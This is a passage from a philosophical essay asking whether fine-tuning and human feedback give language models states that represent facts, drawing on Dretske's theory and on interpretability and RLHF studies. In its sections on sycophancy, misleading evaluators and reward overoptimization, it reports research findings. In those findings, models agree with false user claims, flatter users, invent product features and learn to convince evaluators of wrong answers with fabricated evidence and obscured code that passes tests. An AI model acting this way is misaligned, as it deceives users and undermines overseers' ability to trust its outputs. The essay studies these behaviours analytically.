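For facts, the closest evidence comes from *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026), which tested how twelve open models respond when a user asserts something false. It examined attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The heads that responded most strongly to false statements were largely the same as those that responded when a user gave a wrong answer to a question. In Gemma-2-2B, silencing these heads raised how often the model agreed with false claims from 28 to 81 per cent, but its accuracy in judging isolated statements barely changed, from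 69 to 70 per cent. The heads seem to help the model avoid agreeing with a mistaken user, while other parts can evaluate the statement without them.

Pandey then compared Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same base weights but newer post-training. Agreement with false claims fell from 39 to 3.5 per cent, although most of the same heads remained important for both tasks. Removing the direction associated with the user's false claim raised agreement by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and by 27 in the newer one. Agreement had more room to rise in the newer model because it started lower, but the effect also grew as a share of that room, from about 17 to 28 per cent. We would expect this if post-training had given an existing signal more influence.

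Preference fine-tuning can also have the opposite effect. After DPO turned Mistral 7B into Zephyr, the model agreed with false claims 3.6 times as often, but the ranking of its heads stayed nearly the same. A signal can therefore remain in a model even when training makes the model's answers reflect it less.

Ying and colleagues found a larger change inside the models. They trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and tested them on cases where a model had dropped its original answer to agree with a user. The probes scored 0.74 on the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 on the chat versions. Post-training had apparently moved the representation of this kind of falsehood away from that of other falsehoods. Pandey, however, found that probes transferred equally well before and after a short round of DPO. The results may be compatible, because Ying and colleagues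 compared base models with fully post-trained ones, while Pandey's models had already been instruction-tuned before DPO.

Fine-tuning can also make a model's claims less dependent on information it still has. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested shopping assistants that received a table of product features. For cases where the table showed that a product lacked a desired feature, training one model for immediate user satisfaction raised how often it claimed the product had the feature from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent. The model's answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggested that it had not become equally confused about the features. These answers are outputs too, so they don't identify an internal state that survived training, but they fit the view that training changed how the model used information more than it changed the information itself.

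### Which description fits the evidence

The evidence doesn't suggest that preference fine-tuning builds most of a model's fact-tracking states. The truth direction and the locations of factual knowledge were already present in the base models, and DPO changes few of the weights. Du and colleagues' one-way patching is consistent with some new representations forming, but nobody has shown that the preference stage creates them.

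A new role is harder to distinguish from a change in expression, because the same reward can produce both. A model that stops agreeing with a mistaken user may have learned to give more weight to its signal that the claim is false, or it may have learned to disagree with users more often whatever they say. The larger effect of removing a direction in Llama 3.3 and the effect of silencing the heads in Gemma both support a new role. But both results come from a single-author preprint, and Du and colleagues found that the truth direction steers base and fine-tuned models about equally well. The best-supported view is that fine-tuning mostly reuses states from pre-training and in some situations changes how much they influence the answer.

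The comparisons show what states a fine-tuned model has and some of what they do, but not why training kept them. This is less than Coelho Mollo and Millière need, because a state can also gain influence as a by-product of selection.

### An experiment on why a state persists

Pandey's study comes closest to the required experiment. Pandey trained two models with DPO on 1,000 pairs that favoured correcting the user, and gave copies of them equivalent training on neutral pairs. Agreement with false claims fell by 93 per cent in one model and 46 per cent in the other. A probe for such agreement detected other falsehoods about as well after either kind of training as before. But since the signal also survived neutral training, training of this kind was apparently not going to disrupt it. The training also adjusted only a small set of added weights, which made damage to existing states less likely.

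A better experiment would put a state at risk. Researchers could start with an instruction-tuned model and find a state that carries information about size and distance, using interventions to check that it affects answers about what is visible. They could then weaken its influence by halving the weights through which later layers read it. Several copies of the weakened model would receive preference fine-tuning on the same questions and the same pairs of answers, with these differences:

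- In the accuracy run, the preferences favour the accurate answer.
- In the style run, they favour the shorter answer, and the researchers balance the pairs so that length is unrelated to accuracy.
- In the shuffled run, they favour the accurate answer, but during training the researchers replace the state's activation for each question with its activation for another question.

The shuffled run is the important control. The state is as active as before, and the judges reward the same answers, but the activation no longer carries information about the question the model is answering. If the state still regained its influence, its information about size and distance would not be the reason.

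After training, the researchers would stop the shuffling, remove the state from each copy and measure how much its accuracy on new questions fell. Suppose removing the state originally lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points, but by only 10 after the weakening. If removing it lowered accuracy by 18 points after the accuracy run but by about 10 after the other two, the state would have recovered because its information helped the model give the answers that the judges preferred. If it recovered just as much in the style run, ordinary training would explain the recovery without any reward for accuracy. A failure to recover would be less informative, since the model might have learned to rely on another state.

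The researchers would need to repeat the runs with the training data in different random orders, and choose the state before seeing the results. Otherwise, some of the thousands of directions in a large model would appear to recover by chance.

A further run could test whether the state's recovery depends on the facts or on common belief. The questions would include many with a popular but false answer, such as whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and the preferences would favour that answer over the true one. If the state recovered its influence on those questions in the accuracy run but not in this run, its recovery would depend on preferences that follow the facts.

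## Does human feedback select for truth, helpfulness or approval?

In the experiment just described, researchers who know the answers decide which preferences the model trains on. The raters who decide this in ordinary preference fine-tuning often don't know the answers, so training favours true answers only to the extent that the raters prefer them.

### What raters are asked, and what they can check

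OpenAI published an unusually full account of its raters in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. When helpfulness to the user conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, their instructions were to put helpfulness first for the training data and last only in the final evaluations. So a contractor ranking training data could have followed the instructions and still placed a full, useful answer with one false detail above a thin but correct one.

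Anthropic gave its raters more discretion. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues mostly let them use their own sense of what was helpful or harmful. The researchers didn't focus on honesty, because they thought other techniques might train it better than human feedback, and they didn't expect raters to do much fact-checking. Raters often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work, although they could have checked the addresses by trying them.

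Coelho Mollo and Millière require accuracy to be an explicit criterion. OpenAI's training data met this requirement, although accuracy ranked second, and Anthropic's data hardly met it.

Raters also disagree with each other. Two of OpenAI's contractors agreed on about 73 per cent of comparisons, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their raters on about 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50. If two raters each pick the better response with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². On these assumptions, *q* is about 0.84 for 73 per cent agreement and about 0.75 for 63 per cent.

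Raters' independent mistakes tend to cancel out over many thousands of comparisons, but shared mistakes remain and make agreement between raters look better. If every rater believed the myth about the Great Wall, they would all prefer the false answer.

One remedy is to make checking easier. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) searched the web and quoted its sources, so that raters could judge whether the quotations supported the answer without researching the question themselves. Nakano and colleagues warned that this gives a model an incentive to choose sources that raters will find convincing, even when those sources don't represent the evidence fairly.

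### Criteria that involve the world, and choices that may not

Coelho Mollo and Millière say helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty all arguably involve the world. Helpfulness and harmlessness clearly do. Instructions for descaling a kettle are helpful only if following them removes the limescale, and advice on mixing cleaning products is harmless only if the mixture doesn't give off a toxic gas.

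Honesty is less straightforward because an honest answer only has to match what the speaker believes, which may be a myth. Ouyang and colleagues assessed truthfulness instead, since they had no way to find out what a model believes. The argument also depends on truthfulness rather than honesty. An earlier version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper uses both words for a single criterion.

But even if a criterion depends on the world, raters' choices under it may not follow the world closely. A rater who compares two sets of instructions for descaling a kettle without trying them can judge only whether they look likely to work. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang and colleagues, who also wrote *Machine Bullshit*, showed the judge a simulated outcome of the model's advice before the judge rated it. Models trained on these delayed ratings served users' goals better than models trained on immediate ones,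 which suggests that the judge's first impressions were not a reliable guide to helpfulness.

According to the earlier version of the paper, RLHF "measures LLMs against the world". More accurately, it measures them against what raters think of their answers. This is still enough for a function that involves the world, because whether a rater will like an answer depends on the rater's beliefs and patience, which are facts outside language. But a state with the function of tracking approval would represent raters, and the argument is supposed to show that some states represent walls, cities and uranium.

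*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* similarly concludes that fine-tuning directs a model's states towards human beliefs. It attributes the problem to the requirement of a selection history, which current models do not easily meet. The paper also argues that a model could be competent about the world, at least in the sense of understanding it, without having states directed at it.

We can support the claim about beliefs by varying the facts and the beliefs separately. If the Great Wall had been wide enough to see from the Moon but everyone had still thought it too narrow, raters would have made the same choices, so the training would have been the same. Training would have favored the opposite answer if everyone had thought the wall was visible, even with the wall as narrow as it is.

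A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, whatever anybody believes about flies. Cojocariu objects to Coelho Mollo and Millière that a language model's selection history, unlike the frog's, "borrows its world-connection from human raters" and has none of its own. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that people can easily distort the truths they pass on. It argues that because models have access to the world only through the people who supply the training data and feedback, there is no guarantee in principle that models represent the world.

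A model's connection to the world may still be good even if it depends on raters' beliefs. Raters don't form those beliefs at random, and they can look things up. How much the objection matters depends on how often raters are wrong and how often they discover their mistakes.

### A thousand questions

Suppose raters judge answers to 1,000 questions. Before checking anything, they have the right belief on 900 and share a mistaken belief on the other 100. They approve of an answer if and only if it matches what they believe after any checking. If they check nothing, they approve of true answers on 900 questions and of answers that match common belief on all 1,000.

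Now suppose the raters look up 60 of the 100 disputed questions and correct themselves. True answers win on 960 questions and common-belief answers on 940. In general, if the raters look up *k* of the disputed questions, true answers win on 900 + *k* and common-belief answers on 1,000 − *k*, so true answers win more often when *k* is more than 50.

Both true answers and answers that match common belief win approval on every undisputed question, so those questions don't affect the comparison. Having better informed raters therefore doesn't by itself remove the problem. If raters were wrong on only 10 questions out of 1,000, answers that match common belief would still win more approval than true ones unless the raters looked up more than half of those 10.

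Raters don't know in advance which 100 of the 1,000 questions they have wrong, so to catch 60 of them by checking at random, they would have to look up about 600. In practice, people look up what they're unsure about, and most people who believe a popular myth feel sure of it, so raters may be least likely to check the questions they have wrong.

In another case in the table, the raters look up 60 of the disputed questions, but persuasive false answers lead them to abandon a correct belief on 50 of the others.

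| What the raters do | True answers | Common-belief answers | Answers that match the final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Look up 60 disputed questions | 960 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Look up 60, and are misled on 50 others | 910 | 890 | 1,000 |

Persuasion lowers the win rates of true answers and commonly believed answers by the same amount, because the two were identical on those 50 questions. Answers that match the final verdict win every time, because raters reward answers that match it.

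Training may not be able to find them. If raters look up 60 questions and nobody is misled, a model that matched the verdict would have to give the true answer to those 60 and the false answer to the other 40. If the 40 have nothing in common, the model would have to memorise them one by one, which wouldn't help with new questions. But if the raters always look up medical questions and never historical ones, a model could get full approval by giving true answers about medicine and popular answers about history. It would only need to detect the subject.

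### Agreement with the user

Raters' approval diverges from the truth most visibly in sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five chat models in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found that a user who suggested a wrong answer could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 27 per cent. When a user merely asked whether it was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

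To find out whether preferences were responsible, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and had a language model describe how the two responses differed on 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful or well written. They used these features to predict which response the rater had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, and it raised a response's chance of being chosen by up to about six percentage points, all else being equal. Truthfulness also raised the chance.

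The way Anthropic collected the comparisons may explain part of this. Raters talked with the model themselves and chose between its replies, so they were judging replies that could agree with their own beliefs.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic reply above a short truthful correction 95 per cent of the time. When the truthful reply also explained the mistake, the sycophantic reply scored higher much less often, but still almost half the time for the hardest misconceptions. People mostly preferred the truthful explanation, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

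In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. The small group of users who tried the update before its release had liked it. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) attributes the flattery partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

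*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In controlled experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the sycophantic responses as better and trusted them more, even though these responses made them less willing to repair a conflict. Often no simple fact settles who was right in a quarrel, so the study is better evidence about helpfulness than about truth. If people like these participants supplied the preferences, training would favour advice that served them worse.

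Preference fine-tuning can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the preferences used. In Pandey's study, DPO made one model agree with false claims more often, but it reduced agreement when the preference pairs favoured correcting the user.

### Wrong answers that convince

Sycophancy exploits beliefs a person already has. A model can also earn approval by giving people new false beliefs, as in the last row of the table.

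Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge either an answer to a question about a long passage or a computer program. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could count how often evaluators accepted wrong ones. RLHF raised that rate by 24.1 percentage points for answers about the passages and 18.3 points for programs. The models had become more convincing without becoming more accurate at either task. They had learned to invent evidence and argue consistently for false answers about the passages, and to write code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests evaluators were likely to try.

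Tone has a similar effect. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied how assertive the responses were and asked people to mark the errors. People noticed fewer factual errors in assertive responses. Asking raters to judge accuracy separately therefore doesn't guarantee that their judgments measure it.

*Machine Bullshit* reports that training a shopping assistant for immediate customer satisfaction made it more likely to claim product features without evidence. When the product table didn't mention the feature the customer wanted, the model claimed that the product had it in 20.9 per cent of cases before training and 84.5 per cent afterwards. The customer couldn't contradict the claim at the moment of rating, so the model wasn't penalised for an unsupported "yes".

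### Optimising the score

In RLHF, raters' judgements affect the language model only through the reward model, which predicts them imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they were trained on with 72.4 per cent accuracy and those of new contractors with 69.6 per cent, which is about as often as the contractors agreed with each other. A response can therefore get a high score that no rater would have given it.

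In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how this error grows. Comparing a model's score with human verdicts at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses, optimised a language model against one of these smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

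The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. In one method of optimising, the language model writes several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The gold reward under this method closely fitted

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − γ*d*)

Here *d* is how far the language model has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities), and α and γ are constants. The first term is the real improvement, and the second is the loss from exploiting errors in the reward model. If α is 1 and γ is 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 1 when *d* is 2 and is back to zero when *d* is 4. For reinforcement learning they found *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − γ log *d*), with different constants, which also has a maximum. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline.

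The gold model represents approval, so these results concern the gap between the score and approval. Any gap between approval and truth is additional. The penalty for drift reduces the first gap by limiting *d*, but it doesn't correct for raters who believe a myth, because a reward model can predict their ratings perfectly and still favour the false answer.

### Training for factual accuracy

Some researchers have tried to reward accuracy itself. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) is the closest real counterpart to Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, in which judges rank responses only for truth. Both use DPO, but the 2023 paper uses no human judges.

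Tian and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 write several biographies of the same person. Another language model split each biography into claims, which an automatic method checked against Wikipedia. The biography with the larger share of supported claims became the preferred response. After fine-tuning on such preferences, the model's error rate was 58 per cent lower than that of Meta's own chat version in biographies, and 40 per cent lower in answers to medical questions.

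In this procedure the preference depends on what Wikipedia contains. Where Wikipedia is right, the procedure favours the truth, much as a rater who looked up every question would. It approximates the judges in the example better than most raters do, though it still gets the facts from text that people wrote.

Tian and colleagues also tried a version with no reference text. They turned each claim into a question, asked the original model that question many times, and took the consistency of its answers as a sign that the claim was true. Training on the resulting preferences also reduced errors, as one would expect, since models tend to be more consistent about things they have right. But unlike the version with a reference text, this one gives the facts no new way to influence the preferences. If a model consistently gave the wrong birthplace for someone, the training would favour the wrong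 birthplace, and correcting an encyclopedia would not change that.

Accuracy alone is also an incomplete target, because a model can avoid errors by writing less or by writing true things that don't answer the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report both problems in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), so they combined a reward for correct claims with rewards for detail and relevance. On average across six benchmarks, their model's rate of false claims fell by 23.1 percentage points while its answers became 23 per cent more detailed. This result is harder to explain by caution, because a merely cautious model would have written less.

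### Where approval depends on truth

A defender of the argument can grant that training rewards approval but reply that people often approve of answers because they are true. Williams supports this reply by pointing out that human feedback, unlike pre-training, selects answers based on what they mean.

His discussion of the frog suggests how truth could matter even though the algorithm receives only approval. The frog snaps at small black flying things, but the habit survived because those things were usually flies, which nourished the frog. Similarly, raters might approve of a model's answer because it is true.

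This explanation is right for the 60 questions that raters looked up. The raters changed their minds because the reference work reported the facts, and this reversed the reward. The explanation is also plausible for many of the 900 undisputed questions. People believe that Paris is the capital of France because it is, even if they have never been there. The explanation fails for the 40 disputed questions that nobody checked, where the false answer wins because of what raters believe. If a state earned rewards in all these ways, what it represents depends on how a theory chooses among candidate contents.

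OpenAI's results don't fit a simple rule about where the reply holds. *Aligning Language Models to Follow Instructions* (2022), its announcement of Ouyang and colleagues' work, compares the model before and after preference fine-tuning. The score on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, doubled from 0.206 to 0.413. But on tasks where the model should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising, the rate of invented information rose from 7.8 to 17.2 per cent. One would expect the opposite pattern if ease of checking determined whether feedback selects for truth, since a rater can compare a summary with the text in front of them. Perhaps the instruction to put helpfulness first favoured fuller answers, which leave more room for invention.

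The reply is therefore strongest where raters can check an answer, do check it, and would reject it for being false. A programmer who runs the code, or a doctor who rates answers in her own specialty, meets these conditions fairly well. A rater with three minutes to judge a long passage does not, and neither does a user asking whether his own poem is good. Coelho Mollo and Millière already restrict their claim to domains where training stressed accuracy. They also need to restrict it to those where the raters could recognise accuracy.

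In their Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model's states may track whatever matters "for prediction, reward, or control" without dividing the world up as people do. One example would be a state that tracks what a hurried rater will accept. What such a rater accepts would often be true, but there is no ordinary word for it.

### When the judge is a model or a program

Language models now make many of the comparisons that human raters used to make. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human judges on 85 per cent of comparisons, while the humans agreed with each other on 81 per cent. This is good evidence that a model can predict which answers people will approve of, but it doesn't show that the model can tell which answers are true. On a set of mathematics questions,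 GPT-4 judged the answers wrongly in 14 of 20 cases, in part because the answers misled it about problems that it could solve by itself. With a reference solution, it was wrong in only 3.

A model used as a judge has its own 100 disputed questions. It learned from human text, so it is likely to share some popular mistakes with raters, and it shares even more with a model trained on the same text. In DeepSeek's recent training, the model judges its own responses, so it may misjudge an answer for the same reason it got the answer wrong. However, a model with a search tool can look up every question without fatigue, which would bring *k* close to 100.

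Many of Olmo 3's preference pairs label the stronger model's response as preferred without any judgment of the responses. Training on these pairs can therefore pass on whatever distinguishes the stronger model from the weaker one, including its faults. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that agreement with users can be passed on this way even when the data are neutral.

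Automatic checks remove the raters' beliefs from the final step. If the answer key is correct for all 1,000 questions, matching it is the same as being right, so true answers are rewarded on all 1,000 and common-belief answers on 900. If the key is wrong on 20 questions, true answers are rewarded on 980. For programs, the key is usually a set of tests, and a program can pass them all but fail on an untested input. A key also checks only the result. A model would be rewarded for saying that the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon even if it explained that the wall is always under cloud. Training with a key therefore favours a state that carries information about size and distance only if that state also helps the model get the verdict right on other questions.

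## Would Dretske's theory count these states as representations?

Fred Dretske set out the fullest version of his theory in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He wanted to show how a person's reasons can explain what the person does, even though nerves and muscles already explain the movements. He argues that learning can put an internal state in control of behaviour because of what the state indicates. To apply this to a fine-tuned language model, we have to ask whether any of its states indicates a condition in the world, whether feedback gave that state influence over the model's answers because it indicates that condition, and whether this happened in the model's own learning.

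### Indication and control

Dretske's definition of indication, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, is strict. A state *R* indicates a condition *C* if and only if

P(*C* | *R*) = 1

so *C* must hold every time *R* occurs. This only has to be true under certain background conditions, which Dretske calls channel conditions. *C* doesn't have to cause *R*, and no law of nature has to connect them, but the connection can't be a coincidence. In a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells, a ringing bell indicates that somebody is at the door. If people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels begin to ring them, it no longer does.

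A state can indicate something and affect behaviour without affecting behaviour because of what it indicates. Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, gives the example of using a picture of a black horse to cover a hole in a wall. A picture of a white cow would have covered it just as well. An internal representation helps explain behaviour only if what it represents affects how it controls behaviour.

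Dretske explains how this is possible by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. In an example from his *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are the structuring causes, which explain why moving the mouse has this effect. He argues that facts about representation can be structuring causes of behaviour even though biological events trigger it.

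Dretske's standard case is an animal rewarded for making a certain movement in a certain condition. Suppose a hungry rat gets food if it presses a bar while a light is on. Some state in the rat's brain already occurs only when the light is on, but at first it has no effect on pressing. Getting food changes the rat's brain so that this state causes the rat to press the bar. From then on, the light triggers the state, which triggers the press. The structuring cause is the fact that the state indicated the light, since that is why pressing the bar when the state occurred brought food. The state now has the function of indicating the light, and it misrepresents if a damaged nerve sets it off when the light is off.

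When a language model answers the question about the Great Wall, the prompt is the triggering cause. The structuring causes lie in training, which gave the model's states their effects on its answers.

### Facts that never change

The rat's light goes on and off, but Warsaw was the capital of Poland throughout the training of every current language model. No state of these models could therefore vary during training with whether Warsaw was the capital. A condition that always holds has a probability of 1 whatever else happens, so the equation above, taken alone, would imply that every state indicates that Warsaw is the capital, even a state that responds to full stops. Dretske's ban on coincidence excludes this. Information theory excludes it too, because learning that a condition of probability *p* holds provides −log₂ *p* bits of information, which is zero when *p* is 1.

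Indication depends on when a state occurs within one model. If Kraków had been the capital, people would have written different text, but training on that text would have produced a different model, so this doesn't establish indication. Millikan's theory faces a similar difficulty. She excludes oxygen and gravity from the content of the frog's visual state because they don't vary with it, and by that rule Warsaw's status as the capital might also be a background condition.

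A state that marks statements as true or false avoids the difficulty, because the model can process both true and false statements about facts that never change. Suppose it processes 1,000 statements, half of them true, and the state is active for exactly the true ones. The state is active for "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and inactive for "Kraków is the capital of Poland". For each statement, it provides one bit of information about whether the statement is true. The truth directions that researchers have found in language models are roughly like this.

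In a later formulation that the encyclopedia quotes, Dretske says that a system represents a property across a domain of objects by going into different states for different values of that property. The objects can be walls, lighthouses and bacteria as well as statements. The Great Wall's width doesn't change during training, but the wall differs from a lighthouse in whether a person can see it from a given distance. A state for size and distance can therefore vary with the facts as the model moves from one subject to another.

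One might object that if the world stays fixed, the truth of a statement depends only on which statement it is, so a state that responded to a memorised list of 500 sentences would match the truth equally well. Testing the state on new statements can rule out a memorised list, but not a more general pattern in the text. Even if the state indicates such a pattern, it may also indicate a fact, because a state can indicate several conditions at once. This would still not settle whether the state represents the fact.

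A model might also represent a constant fact by combining states that each vary, such as one for Poland and one for being a capital city. Dretske hoped in 1986 that sophisticated representations could be built from simple perceptual ones. According to the encyclopedia, explaining how is the greatest challenge for theories that use this approach.

### Absent coconuts and unreliable writers

Williams points out that people often use words for things that aren't present. They write about coconuts with no coconut nearby, and about past, future, false and fictional situations. A state that responds to the word "coconut" therefore doesn't indicate that a coconut is present.

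This is less of a problem for a state that marks true statements. A statement about a medieval battle can be true long after the battle, and the state is supposed to be inactive when a statement is false. Fiction is still a problem. If a novel says that a detective took the night train to Lisbon, the sentence reports no fact, but the writer hasn't made a mistake. A state that is active for such sentences because they are true in the story doesn't indicate anything about trains to Lisbon.

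Testimony can satisfy Dretske's definition, but only if writers never make a statement when it is false. That may be nearly true of some reference works on capital cities. On the Great Wall, the web resembles the neighbourhood with the squirrels, because some pages repeat the myth. We could add a channel condition that writers are sincere and well informed, but the theory would then be circular, because the condition mentions writers' intentions and beliefs.

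Dretske also rejected probabilities slightly below 1 because he thought that information should survive being passed on. Suppose 95 per cent were enough. If a report is right about its source 95 per cent of the time, and the source is right about the world 95 per cent of the time, the report may be right about the world only about 90 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025). The chain would then fall below the standard even though each step met it. A language model's connection to the Great Wall has at least three steps: from the wall to a writer's belief, from the belief to the text, and from the text to the model's state.

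But the strict standard causes trouble for animals as well. Learning can recruit a state for indicating a condition only if the state does indicate it, so under this standard the state could never occur without the condition while learning continues. Fodor doubts that real states are so reliable, and learning doesn't seem to need them to be. Suppose a state favours the right answer on 97 of 100 training questions, and every update has the same size. Then 97 updates strengthen its influence and 3 weaken it, so the net effect is 94 per cent of what it would be for a perfectly reliable state. The state's good correlation with the facts therefore explains its influence, and perfect correlation would add little.

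Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to produce representation by combining correlation with function fails, but in a way that points towards a better theory. According to the encyclopedia, Dretske's writing contains hints of a less strict notion of indication, which he never developed. The theory seems to need some such notion if it is to apply to rats, and it would then be unfair to hold language models to the stricter one.

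### Being caused by the facts

Karen Neander's theory avoids the problem by replacing indication with causation. According to the encyclopedia, she thinks perceptual systems have "response functions", where a system responds to something if that thing causes it to do something else. If selection favoured a visual system for going into a certain state in response to red things, that state represents red, even if other things set it off many times during the period of selection. The theory also answers Millikan and Papineau's objection that functions concern a state's effects and so can't concern its causes. Changing state in response to red is something a visual system does, so selection can favour it.

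But selection can't favour a sensitivity that a system never had. A frog's visual system responds to how a fly looks but not to how nutritious it is, so on Neander's theory the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving rather than food.

The same reasoning counts against treating a model's stored knowledge as representations. When the model answers the question about the Great Wall, the words of the prompt activate the state for size and distance. If somebody widened the wall overnight, the same words would activate the same state the next day. The wall's width helped shape the model through what people wrote, but it doesn't activate the state, so fine-tuning can't have favoured the state for responding to it.

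Facts that a user reports are a better case. Suppose a sailor tells the model that a lighthouse is ten miles away. If the lighthouse had been two miles away, the sailor would have said so, and the model's state would have been different. The state then responds to the distance by way of the sailor's words. Under Neander's rule for such chains, when selection favours a system's response to both a nearer and a more distant cause, the state represents the distant one if the system responded to the distant one by means of responding to the nearer one. A visual state therefore represents an object rather than the light it reflects. The model's state could likewise represent the distance rather than the words, but only if the prompts used in training reported real distances. If someone made up the sailor to test the model, no lighthouse caused the words.

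Neander intends her theory only for perception. She doesn't claim to explain thoughts about tomorrow, since tomorrow can't cause them. A model's knowledge of the Great Wall is more like a memory than a perception, so her theory may not apply to it.

### Why the state gained its influence

Dretske's theory also requires that the state gained its influence because of what it indicates. A state might carry information about size and distance but gain influence because it makes answers sound confident. That information would then not explain the state's influence, so the state would fail this requirement.

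The shuffled-activation experiment proposed earlier would test whether the state's information is a structuring cause of the model's answers. Pandey's comparison of two Llama models is the closest existing evidence, but it doesn't show why the signal gained influence.

Each update is based on a few particular prompts, so no single update depends on the general fact that a state indicates size and distance. But that fact can explain why the updates add up. If the state favoured the right answer on only half the questions, updates of equal size would cancel out. A rat's learning is similar in that each pellet follows one press of the bar.

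The rewards for a language model also depend on people's judgments. The rat can still learn about the light when its rewards depend on a person's judgment. Suppose an experimenter watches the light and drops a food pellet by hand whenever it is on. The experimenter's belief is now a link between the light and the food, but the rat's state still gains control over its behavior because the state occurs when the light is on. If the experimenter guessed instead of watching, the food would no longer follow the light, and this explanation would fail. Raters who check an answer are like the experimenter who watches the light, and raters who rely on a popular myth are like the one who guesses.

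Dretske restricts theories of thought in a way that might seem to exclude raters. In *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, first published in 1994, Dretske (2000) argues that to understand something we must know how to make it from parts we already understand. A recipe for candy can't list candy as an ingredient. For the same reason, he says, a recipe for thought can't include interpretive attitudes, "not even the attitudes and stances of others" (quoted in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III*).

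Dretske is arguing against the idea that something has thoughts because somebody interprets it as having them. Raters don't have to interpret the model's internal states, and most don't know these states exist. Their judgments matter as causes of the reward, as the experimenter's do. But people are harder to remove from the Great Wall example than from the experiment, where we could wire the light to a food dispenser. A program can compare the model's answer with a stored one, but someone first had to find out how wide the wall is and write down the answer. So fine-tuning on such questions doesn't show how to make content from scratch, though it could still explain how a new system gets content of its own from people who already have it. Coelho Mollo and Millière need only this when they call a model's representations non-basic.

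### The model's own learning

By 1988 Dretske no longer thought that every representation must come from learning, but he still required learning for the kind of content that explains behaviour. He reasoned that natural selection may explain why the moths alive today have a certain reflex, but not why a particular moth's nerves produce it. In the same way, an orchestra's policy of hiring only players who can sight-read explains why all its members can sight-read, but not why any one of them can. Learning, however, changes the individual. In one of Dretske's examples, a bird gets sick from eating a monarch butterfly and afterwards avoids the harmless viceroy, which looks much the same. The bird's own encounter with the monarch explains why it now flies away when it sees a viceroy.

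Fine-tuning is closer to the bird's learning than to natural selection, because it changes the parameters of a single network. Developers sometimes also train several versions of a model and release the most accurate. Choosing among versions is like the orchestra's hiring. It explains why the released model is accurate, but not why the model's states affect its answers as they do.

A company may run thousands of copies of a trained model, none of which was trained separately, and this raises a question about what counts as the individual. Each copy's parameters have their values because feedback changed the original, so the feedback is still a structuring cause of what the copy writes. It seems reasonable to treat the trained set of parameters as the individual, however many machines run it.

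DeepSeek's merged model is a harder case. Specialist models received the rewards, and the merged model then learned to match their probabilities. If a state in the merged model gained influence because it helped with this matching, the original feedback is part of the specialists' history. The merged model's training selected for agreement with the specialists, and the facts influenced that selection only through the specialists' accuracy.

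Dretske denied that computers have intentionality in *Machines and the mental* (1985), a lecture to the American Philosophical Association. He thought even a small concession would matter. In a passage quoted in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, he wrote that once the barriers between mind and machine have been breached, we have no reason to think they will last. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), he adds that computers don't really handle numerical information, because symbols are information only if they have some relevance for whatever manipulates them.

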